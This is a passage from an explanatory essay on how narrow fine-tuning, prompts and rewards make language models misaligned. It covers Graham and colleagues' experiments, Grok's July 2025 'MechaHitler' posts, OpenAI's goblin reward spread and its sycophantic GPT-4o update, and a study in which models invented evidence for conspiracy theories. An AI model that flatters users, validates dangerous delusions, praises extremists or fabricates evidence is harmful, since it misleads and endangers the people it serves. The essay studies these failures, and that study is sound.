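A model can also imitate examples without being trained on them. In few-shot prompting, a user puts several examples in the prompt and the model continues in the same manner. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. Comparing the results with those from fine-tuning helps separate the effect of showing the model examples from the effect of further training.

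On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On the ten other subjects, fine-tuning on right-leaning answers moved the average by about 0.2, while prompting with them moved it by about 0.01. With left-leaning answers, fine-tuning moved the average by about 0.2 and prompting by about 0.15.

Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting indicates the direction of the change and fine-tuning takes it further. This fits the left-leaning model fairly well. For the right-leaning model, prompting gave almost no indication of the change on average, and on criminal justice it moved the model slightly to the left. The comparison is also uneven, since the prompted model received five examples once and the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples four times each.

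### Accurate and false advice about food

The food-safety datasets separate false content from an unusual tone. Graham and colleagues wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. The first was accurate and scientific. The second was also accurate but sounded like a wellness magazine, with talk of pure and wholesome food. The third was false. For example, one false answer recommended trusting the senses over a thermometer.

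They also gave the models 40 prompts in which a user described a dangerous delusion or plan, such as skipping chemotherapy. A judge scored each answer's pushback from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Food-safety answers | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts | Open questions | Pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.74 |
| Accurate, scientific tone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% | 0.82 |
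| Accurate, wellness tone | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0% | 0.58 |
| False | 0.63 | 0.60 | 69% | 0.10 |

Training on false answers did by far the most damage. The resulting model supported a user who had stopped taking insulin, and it cast doubt on well-documented atrocities. Its accuracy on school mathematics also fell from 94.6% to 78.4%, so some of the change may reflect a general loss of ability. The other models that Graham and colleagues tested on mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's score.

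This result is weak evidence about harmless text, because false advice about food can make people ill. The wellness-style answers are a better test. Training on them led to no extreme answers to the open questions, but it made the model less likely to correct dangerous beliefs. When a user blamed a 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, the fine-tuned model offered sympathy, whereas the original model had firmly corrected the mistake.

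Graham and colleagues also report that the wellness-style model became more credulous about subjects as distant as architecture and history. That measure is less convincing because the model's score rose by 0.27 even on neutral questions about hobbies and games, while the scientific model's score fell by 0.27. The judge may have been responding partly to tone.

### Sports teams and risky choices

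If a model generalises from economics to politics, it might also generalise from regional loyalties to politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each on about a hundred answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy's answers named teams from coastal American states, and the other's named teams from the South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

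The prediction failed. Terry asked the models to rate their support for nine political positions and institutions on a scale from 0 to 9, and the two fine-tuned models usually gave similar ratings. Both models' ratings rose for gun rights, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one.

Some ratings were still far from the original model's. The original almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, but both fine-tuned models sometimes rated theirs at 1. They also often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, while the original rated its support at 5.

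The fine-tuned models' ratings were generally more spread out than those of the original model, which put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of conventional answers therefore increased entropy on unrelated questions, even though the training did not reward higher entropy.

A rating of 1 may not reflect a consistent position. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain that rating, it sometimes said that it didn't support gay marriage, sometimes that the answer should have been 9, and sometimes that marriage equality is a basic right. The coastal model was often incoherent. Terry suggests the models may have become noisier, or may simply have learned to state opinions, since the original model usually denied having any.

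In another informal experiment, a researcher fine-tuned a model on apparently harmless examples of risky economic decisions. The model then preferred alternative media that promote conspiracy theories. A reader who examined the data objected that it covered risk-taking in general and consistently contradicted the conventional advice to choose the safe option. On this view, the data taught the model to be contrarian, which would explain its preference for contrarian media. If so, developers who reward a model for rejecting conventional answers could get a similar side effect.

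### Explanation 1: an inferred character

One explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model write like the sort of person who would have written the training text. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of authors, and a model can imitate most of them. Someone who gives users insecure code without warning them is probably more malicious than average, and may give bad advice on other subjects too.

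Commenters on *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* compare this to updating a probability. Suppose a model's output is a mixture of two characters, with 99.9% of the weight on a helpful assistant and 0.1% on a provocateur. Suppose also that each training answer is 1.2 times as likely to come from the provocateur. After $n$ independent answers, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{provocateur})}{P(\text{assistant})}=\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times 1.2^{\,n}$$

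The provocateur's share is about 4% after 20 answers and 90% after 50. Each answer is only slightly more typical of a provocateur, so a moderator who checked them one at a time might find nothing wrong. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the example shows how weak signals can add up when they all point the same way.

The control experiments fit this explanation well. Insecure code written for a security class suggests a helpful teacher, and training on it caused no misalignment in the main tests. Rewriting the right-leaning economics answers in ChatGPT's usual tone made them sound more like the ordinary assistant, and extreme answers to open questions almost disappeared. Graham and colleagues also noticed that the original academic version accepted race science when a prompt presented it in scholarly terms but resisted conspiracy theories, as some academics might.

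The sports experiment fits this explanation less well. Fans of Southern teams are more conservative on average than fans of coastal teams, so an inferred character should have produced the difference Terry predicted. A list of team names may be too weak a clue to suggest a character.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of emergent misalignment differ fundamentally from those of a change of character, and they reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They also measured how far test prompts were from the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representations. After training, prompts closer to the centre tended to produce more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, where −1 would mean that harm always fell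 as distance increased.

Their result suggests that the spread is more gradual than the word "character" implies. That result alone doesn't explain why the same insecure code had different effects depending on why the user asked for it.

### Explanation 2: a broad change is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. But it would have to learn both the new behaviour and the limits on when it applies, and behaving badly everywhere may be simpler.

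*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) tested this by training models that misbehaved broadly and models that misbehaved only on the subject of their training data. Adding a KL penalty during fine-tuning made it possible to train the narrow kind. The broad solution fitted the training data better and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the model's parameters, so ordinary training would tend to find it first.

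This explains why a change spreads, but not why popular tastes cause less misalignment than unpopular ones. It is also compatible with the idea that the model infers a character, since "write as a malicious person would" is a simple rule that covers many subjects.

Researchers disagree about what the broad solution looks like inside a model. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction in their internal representations. Li and colleagues found no general direction that transfers from one misaligned model to another.

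### Explanation 3: lost safety training

Fine-tuning may also weaken earlier safety training. Graham and colleagues cite several studies in which models became less safe after fine-tuning on almost any dataset, including harmless ones. The usual explanation is forgetting, in which training on data without refusals makes the model less likely to refuse.

If forgetting were the whole explanation, similar datasets should have similar effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmless versions of the same datasets don't cause comparable misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed near-zero misalignment.

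Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. This version complied with such requests much more often, but it gave more aligned answers on a range of other tests. Refusing fewer harmful requests is therefore different from volunteering harmful answers.

The loss of safety training probably still contributes to misaligned answers. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, noted in a comment on *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce 1 to 2% misaligned answers on these questions. That rate is small compared with Woodruff's 15.9%, but it could account for much of a weak effect.

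A general loss of caution could also explain some economics results that a political character wouldn't predict. The right-leaning model became more extreme on left-wing prompts as well as right-wing ones, and balanced economics raised both scores. However, the right-leaning model pushed back more firmly against dangerous delusions than the original did (0.82 compared with 0.74), so it hadn't lost caution everywhere.

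These results favour an inferred character as the explanation for which views a model expresses unprompted. They also suggest that lost safety training partly explains how readily it complies with an extreme prompt. Broad changes are relatively easy to learn, which would help explain why either effect reaches subjects far from those in the training text. None of the experiments tests all of these explanations on the same models and data, and Domingues and colleagues describe the question as open.

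### Small, uniform datasets

Unlike the datasets that companies use, most of these are small, and every example points in the same direction. Weak signals add up fastest under those conditions. Graham and colleagues cite Minder and others, who argue that such narrow training is an unrealistic stand-in for full fine-tuning and that researchers should mix in ordinary data.

The results can also depend on details that have little to do with the content. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length explained most of the almost immediate recovery from misalignment that a few good examples seemed to produce. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Many studies also use fewer than ten test questions, which makes their rates uncertain.

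Graham and colleagues addressed the criticism about realism partly by creating datasets that a company might plausibly use, such as 62 answers about business and finance, 50 about workplace policy and 50 promoting food supplements. The finance and workplace datasets produced 73 to 90% of the average political shift of the main economics datasets. But extreme answers to open questions were much rarer, at 8% for right-leaning finance, 3% for supplements and 0% for left-leaning finance and workplace policy.

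Graham and colleagues also retrained the economics models on the 200 economics answers mixed with 200 generic answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The left-leaning model kept about half of its political shift, which remained statistically significant in all ten subjects. The right-leaning model kept a statistically significant shift in only two, the environment and science. They suggest that adding generic answers affects the right-leaning model more because GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with.

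On the right-wing prompts, mixing lowered the right-leaning model's extremity score from 0.40 to 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the original model. The mixed models weren't tested on the left-wing prompts or the open questions, so it is unclear how often they would give an extreme answer when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

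## What happened when such output reached the public?

Graham and colleagues tested their models in private, but companies sometimes discover similar side effects only after changing a chatbot that millions of people use. In April 2025, after OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards in training, an update to GPT-4o caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted praise of Hitler days after its developer gave it new instructions. In late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI traced increasing mentions of goblins in its models' answers to a reward for a playful style.

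Neither company was trying to encourage exploration, and according to its developer, the Grok case didn't involve fine-tuning. The cases are therefore indirect evidence about exploratory fine-tuning, but they show how changing instructions or rewards can have unplanned effects.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company owned by Elon Musk. X users can tag it in a post, and it replies in public. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before each conversation. A new system prompt changes the text that the model continues, and therefore the probabilities of its answers, but does not change its parameters.

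In June 2025, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the replies included many falsehoods, such as claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear whether xAI trained Grok on any of these replies.

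Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's public instructions. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI now told the chatbot to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated.

By Tuesday, 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it named Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why, Grok recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps. Some of the users were neo-Nazis who goaded the chatbot. That day xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims, and Grok stopped posting text replies.

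This was the second such episode in two months. In May, Grok had brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

### The lines that xAI identified

Late on 11 July, xAI apologised and gave a different explanation from the one in most news reports. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of the statement. According to xAI, an update to code upstream of Grok brought back a set of outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours.

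To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what changes, and named three passages. The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told Grok to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating information from the original post.

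xAI said that these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances for the sake of an engaging answer. They also led it to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

The line about tone explains much of what happened. If a model has to match the tone of a hateful thread, the most probable reply is another hateful post. A developer who tested the instruction only on ordinary threads, such as one about gardening, would have seen friendly replies and might not have noticed a problem.

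### Was the underlying model a cause?

xAI also said that the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", in the wording that Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes. Some evidence supports this. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters applied xAI's past system prompts to Grok and asked it 41 political questions under each one. By 11 July, changes to the instructions had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right. A version sold to businesses, which runs without those instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

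Instructions alone can therefore change the political leaning of Grok's answers considerably. But the questions were about subjects such as government and the economy, so the test doesn't show that instructions alone could make Grok praise Hitler.

The timing also conflicts with xAI's account. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes an exchange from the weekend before the 7 July update. A user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok answered that it was and named Jewish executives. According to NBC News, an earlier answer on the subject had criticised "antisemitic myths". Grok's answers vary between requests, so two of them prove little. Still, the outdated lines can't explain a post that came before them. The public instructions might explain it, or some other change that xAI didn't disclose.

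Musk appeared to contradict his own company. He wrote in a post on 12 July that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, and said the difficulty was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). The foundation model is the large pretrained model on which Grok runs.

Tufekci (2025), in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, similarly argues that the training data of chatbots in general includes some of the vilest text on the internet, and that a system prompt can only nudge a model away from it. She points to Tay, an early Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist and antisemitic posts soon after its release, long before Grok existed.

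xAI and Tufekci could both be right. xAI described what had changed, and Tufekci described why the change was dangerous. An instruction can only make a model more likely to write text that it was already able to write. The three lines would have done less damage in a model that gave hateful text a much lower probability to begin with.

A third explanation involves fine-tuning. Futurism reports that a person who had worked closely with Grok models told *The Information* that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version released on X seemed to lack some basic controls developers usually add after pretraining. The report is second-hand and its source is anonymous, but if it is correct, the instructions exposed a gap that safety training normally fills.

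xAI could test these explanations by giving several models the three lines and the same threads, then counting the hateful replies. In its statement, xAI identified the lines but did not report failure rates with and without them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that the company has disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, and that Grok's revised instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, a congressional task force asked whether xAI's evaluations before the May and July updates had given any warning.

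### What a prompt can reveal about fine-tuning

xAI attributed Grok's output to a looser prompt. A developer can undo that kind of change by deleting a few lines, but a change to a model's parameters lasts until the developer retrains the model or restores an older copy.

Fine-tuning and prompting also don't always have the same effect. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, for example, right-leaning answers about economics affected a model's answers on other subjects far more when they were used for fine-tuning than when they were put in a prompt. So we can't tell from the July posts what would happen if xAI fine-tuned Grok to be politically incorrect. But the posts do show that a widely used model could easily produce extremist text, which makes it more likely that training with a badly chosen reward could also lead to such text.

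The viral "MechaHitler" posts continued to affect Grok's answers after the lines were deleted. By 15 July, xAI had found that Grok 4, the next version, would search the internet when a user asked for its surname. The software developer Willison (2025) records on his blog that those searches turned up the posts, and that Grok sometimes gave "MechaHitler" as its name. xAI changed the prompt again.

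Later tests by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, suggest a broader weakness. Between August and October 2025, the League held more than 25,000 chats with six companies' models about antisemitic and extremist claims. Responses scored highest if they identified the request as harmful and explained why. The Ukrainian news site Babel reported in *Дослідження* that Grok came last with 21 points out of 100 and Claude first with 80. The test measured how well models recognise and counter such claims, not how often they make them unprompted.

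### A reward that spread goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case closer to the subject, because it arose from fine-tuning with a reward for an unusual style. It explains how OpenAI's models acquired a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4.

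ChatGPT users could then choose among several personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor and included the statement that the world's strangeness "must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

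The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for answering in the Nerdy style. To check that reward, it compared answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same problem that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the answers with creatures. Nobody had decided to reward mentions of goblins, but the reward was supposed to detect playfulness, and those mentions evidently counted as playful.

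OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creatures became more common in answers both with and without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had risen tenfold from 1% to 10%, a rate of 0.01% without it would have risen to about 0.1%.

The goblins are a clear case of a reward for one kind of prompt changing a commercial model's answers to other kinds. The formula for the best policy treats every prompt separately, so it predicts no such change.

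OpenAI describes a second way the habit of mentioning goblins could spread, through training data. During reinforcement learning a model writes many answers, and developers reuse some of them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the playful answers contained goblins. Once those answers were among the examples, a model could learn the habit by imitation, without being rewarded for it. It would then mention goblins more often, and some of those answers could end up in the next set of examples.

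When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also unusually common, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. But GPT-5.5, whose training began before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. This is consistent with the habit having spread through training data, but the Nerdy reward may also have been part of GPT-5.5's training. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that separates these two possible causes.

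OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, after employees noticed the habit there in GPT-5.5.

Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If a reward for an irreverent or provocative style happened to favour hints of a cover-up, those hints could spread by the same two routes, and they would be much harder to trace because they have no single word in common. Even the goblins took OpenAI months to trace. It first counted them because a safety researcher had noticed a few, but the numbers didn't look alarming. It found the connection to the Nerdy personality only after the larger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted another analysis.

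Training had replaced some ordinary metaphors with a single odd one about goblins, which the models repeated until users complained. The change also didn't make their output more varied in any useful sense.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI weakened a restraint on GPT-4o, without removing it, in an update that reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

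OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

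An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer a score of 1 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the users' rating reverses those scores. The two answers are equally probable under the reference model, and β is 0.1. If training uses only the primary reward, the ideal model flatters the user 1.8% of the time. That rises to 12% if the users' rating makes up a quarter of the total reward, and to 50% if it makes up half. The primary reward's scores are the same in all three cases, but the users' rating counteracts them in the last two.

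OpenAI has not published the weights it used, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Several checks before release could have caught the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, not on flattery of users who meant no harm. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. This result was not reassuring, because user approval was also part of what training had rewarded, and a test based on approval tends to miss faults that users enjoy.

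Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday, 27 April, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous model the next day. Since then it has added sycophancy to its release tests and said that behavioural problems can block a launch.

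OpenAI's findings don't include conspiracy theories, but users made stronger claims at the time than OpenAI did. One user complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model told people they were "divine and chosen". These reports may well be accurate, but OpenAI didn't confirm them, and they can't establish how often the model encouraged a delusion or whether the update was the cause.

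A model that validates doubts would probably also validate a user's suspicion that the government is hiding something. In that respect GPT-4o resembled Grok, whose instructions led it to reinforce users' existing leanings. With both models, much of the risk depends on what the user already believes or suspects. A test that counts conspiracy theories in answers to neutral questions would miss that part of the risk.

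### Telling models to argue for a conspiracy theory

Neither company measured how its chatbot's output affected people's beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. They then exchanged several messages with a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories false.

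The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average, and when it argued against one, belief fell by 12.1 points. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference because the standard model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the one without them.

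In both experiments, the system prompt instructed the model to make the most compelling case possible, argue as a confident expert, and keep going if the participant changed the subject. It also explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence.

In the third experiment, the standard GPT-4o had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the theories rose by only 4.6 points, while arguing against them remained about as effective as before.

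The last experiment again allowed models to lie and compared four leading models of early 2026. The table shows the results from all four experiments when models were told to argue for a theory. A fact-checking model decided which claims were false.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
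| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so belief fell among the people it was supposed to persuade. Costello and colleagues conclude that a capable model can resist such instructions, but that developers have to design for it. The experiment doesn't show which part of GPT-5.2's training led it to resist, or whether it would resist as much if told to argue for an unpopular hypothesis that might be right, such as the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1983.

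### Permission to lie

When required to be accurate, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations. In these, it often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief among those participants fell by 14.4 points. In the other conversations, it argued for the theory but was only 64% as effective as the standard model with permission to lie.

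Because Costello and colleagues withdrew the permission and added the requirement at the same time, it's impossible to tell from the experiment how much effect either had alone. The standard GPT-4o might have invented much less evidence if nobody had said that it could. The researchers also recruited each experiment's participants separately and didn't preregister the third experiment, or commit to its analysis in advance. But arguments against the theories worked about equally well in all three GPT-4o experiments, so it's unlikely that the participants in the third were just harder to persuade.

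Accuracy didn't remove the effect entirely. In the third experiment, belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. When the standard GPT-4o had permission to lie, it raised belief by 11.5 points even in its most accurate quarter. A model can mislead with true statements if it picks the suspicious ones and leaves out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Checking each claim separately would miss much of the problem, as it would with the conspiratorial texts that Bates and colleagues studied.

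Some of the results are more reassuring. After each conversation in favour of a theory, participants learned that the model might have misled them, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. Arguments against the theories also moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

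People were also more cautious about what they would share. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued in favour, that share rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

### What this implies for accidental output

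In these experiments, people told the models to promote conspiracy theories. The results therefore can't show how often a model would do so unprompted, or whether exploratory fine-tuning would make that more common. They are more informative about how such output could affect readers.

Even there, the figures probably overstate the effect of a typical accident. The participants were already undecided, and the models argued confidently for several minutes. A stray claim in an answer about something else would get less attention, and Grok's replies on X are usually under 450 characters. On the other hand, every misled participant received a correction straight away, while someone who reads an accidental falsehood usually doesn't, because nobody knows that a correction is needed.

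Instructing a model to be accurate is also less certain to help if its training has gone wrong. The instruction works only if the model can distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones, as the standard GPT-4o largely could, and fine-tuning on false claims might damage that ability. Costello and colleagues didn't test the instruction on the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, or on any model trained to favour unconventional claims.

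## Would removing fringe text from the training data prevent the problem?

Removing fringe text would probably make a model produce less of it, but it wouldn't prevent the problem. Filters miss some documents, and text that looks harmless can still push a model toward extreme answers. Some experiments also suggest that a model is easier to correct if its training data included some of the text its developers want it to avoid.

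### The case for removal

A model can't easily imitate text that wasn't in its training data. In the ulcer example, the reference model assigned a probability of 0.001 to the claim about drug companies poisoning people, and a reward for originality raised that to 0.091. If filtering had first cut the probability to 0.00001, the same reward would have raised it only to about 0.001.

Filtering helps less when developers flatten the probabilities. If α is twice β, the formula takes square roots of the probabilities, so a hundredfold reduction from filtering becomes about a tenfold one. The claim's probability is then 0.3% instead of 2.8%.

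*Galactica (2022)* trained a language model for science on a curated corpus, then had it continue 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text. Its continuations were substantially less toxic than those of the other models in the comparison, which is consistent with the case for removal. But a scientific corpus differs from ordinary web text in many ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving toxic text out.

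### How a filter works

A typical filter uses a classifier to score each document, for example from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), and drops every document above a threshold.

Suppose a collection has 1 billion documents and 1% of them are toxic. A filter that catches 90% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others would remove 9 million toxic documents and 19.8 million harmless ones. More than two-thirds of the removed documents would be harmless, and 1 million toxic ones would remain. Lowering the filter's threshold would catch more toxic documents but also remove more harmless ones.

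Toxicity is also a poor stand-in for fringe content. Toxicity classifiers mostly detect insults, threats and hatred, so a politely written essay claiming that vaccines contain tracking chips could get a low score.

### Rewriting toxic passages

Developers can also rewrite a toxic passage to remove the toxicity and keep the rest of its content. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, did this with a dataset of hate speech.

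They asked a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite each passage without the toxicity. They also trained a much smaller Qwen2.5 model on the hate speech itself, to help identify toxic words. At each token, their method compares the two models' probabilities. If δ is the distance between them, the strength of the correction is

$$s=\frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

The method then lowers the scores of the tokens that the hate-speech model is most likely to produce relative to the rewriting model. The strength of the intervention is 0.09 when the distance between the two models is 0.1, and 0.41 when the distance is 1, so the method intervenes little where the models agree.

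Finally, the method generates several rewrites and picks the one with the highest average of two scores, lack of toxicity and similarity to the original. A rewrite that scores 0.7 for lack of toxicity and 0.95 for similarity would beat one that scores 0.9 and 0.7.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four older models on the rewritten text. They sampled 25 short continuations of each test prompt and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. The rewritten text covered hatred based on race, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not hostility toward disabled people, which the test also included.

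| Model | Toxic, covered categories | Toxic, disability | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% → 18% | 40% → 19% | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 16% | 55% → 18% | 0.41 → 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 16% | 84% → 19% | 0.42 → 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 13% | 56% → 15% | 0.43 → 0.21 |

The best earlier method brought GPT2-XL down only to 42% in the covered categories. In a separate test on GPT2-XL, fine-tuning on rewrites made without the hate-speech model gave 48%, so the comparison between the two models seems to account for most of the effect.

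The last column of the table shows how many different word pairs a model uses relative to the length of its output. This fell by roughly 40 to 50%, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants exploration. The output also became less fluent by an automatic measure, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by one to about four percentage points.

These results are weaker evidence for removal than they first appear. All four models had already been pretrained on ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a model that never sees hate speech. Shao and colleagues also used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to score the models, so the scores could favour text that merely suits Detoxify.

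The bigger difficulty with fringe text is that the method is meant to preserve meaning, so a claim that an ethnic group secretly controls the banks is still a conspiracy theory after a model has removed the slurs. Shao and colleagues warn that people could misuse such methods to make harmful text look safe.

### Rewriting only the next passage

If developers remove all unsafe text, the model gets no practice in responding to it. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) address this in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* by splitting each document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. A stronger, already trained model rewrites those 128 tokens if they are unsafe but leaves the opening unchanged. The model being trained then learns to continue an unsafe passage safely.

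When given safe text, the rewriter earned a reward only for copying it exactly, which discouraged needless changes. It also needed its own fine-tuning, because the Llama model it was based on refused to rewrite unsafe passages.

A judge model compares possible continuations, such as the original text, the rewrite and attempts by the model in training. Training makes that model more likely to produce the winning continuations. Early on, the original text and the rewrite usually win because the model in training writes badly, but its own attempts win more often as it improves.

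Tan and colleagues first applied this to an already pretrained Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its average score on five sets of safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1 out of 100. When the model was instead trained further on SlimPajama, a more aggressively filtered collection, it scored 77.0. Filtering at that stage did almost nothing for safety, but the model might have kept what it had already learned from less filtered text.

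They also trained models from scratch, which is closer to a test of removal:

| Training from scratch | Safety score | Wins against the original Llama, ordinary openings |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| Rewritten text | 96.7 | 1.6% |
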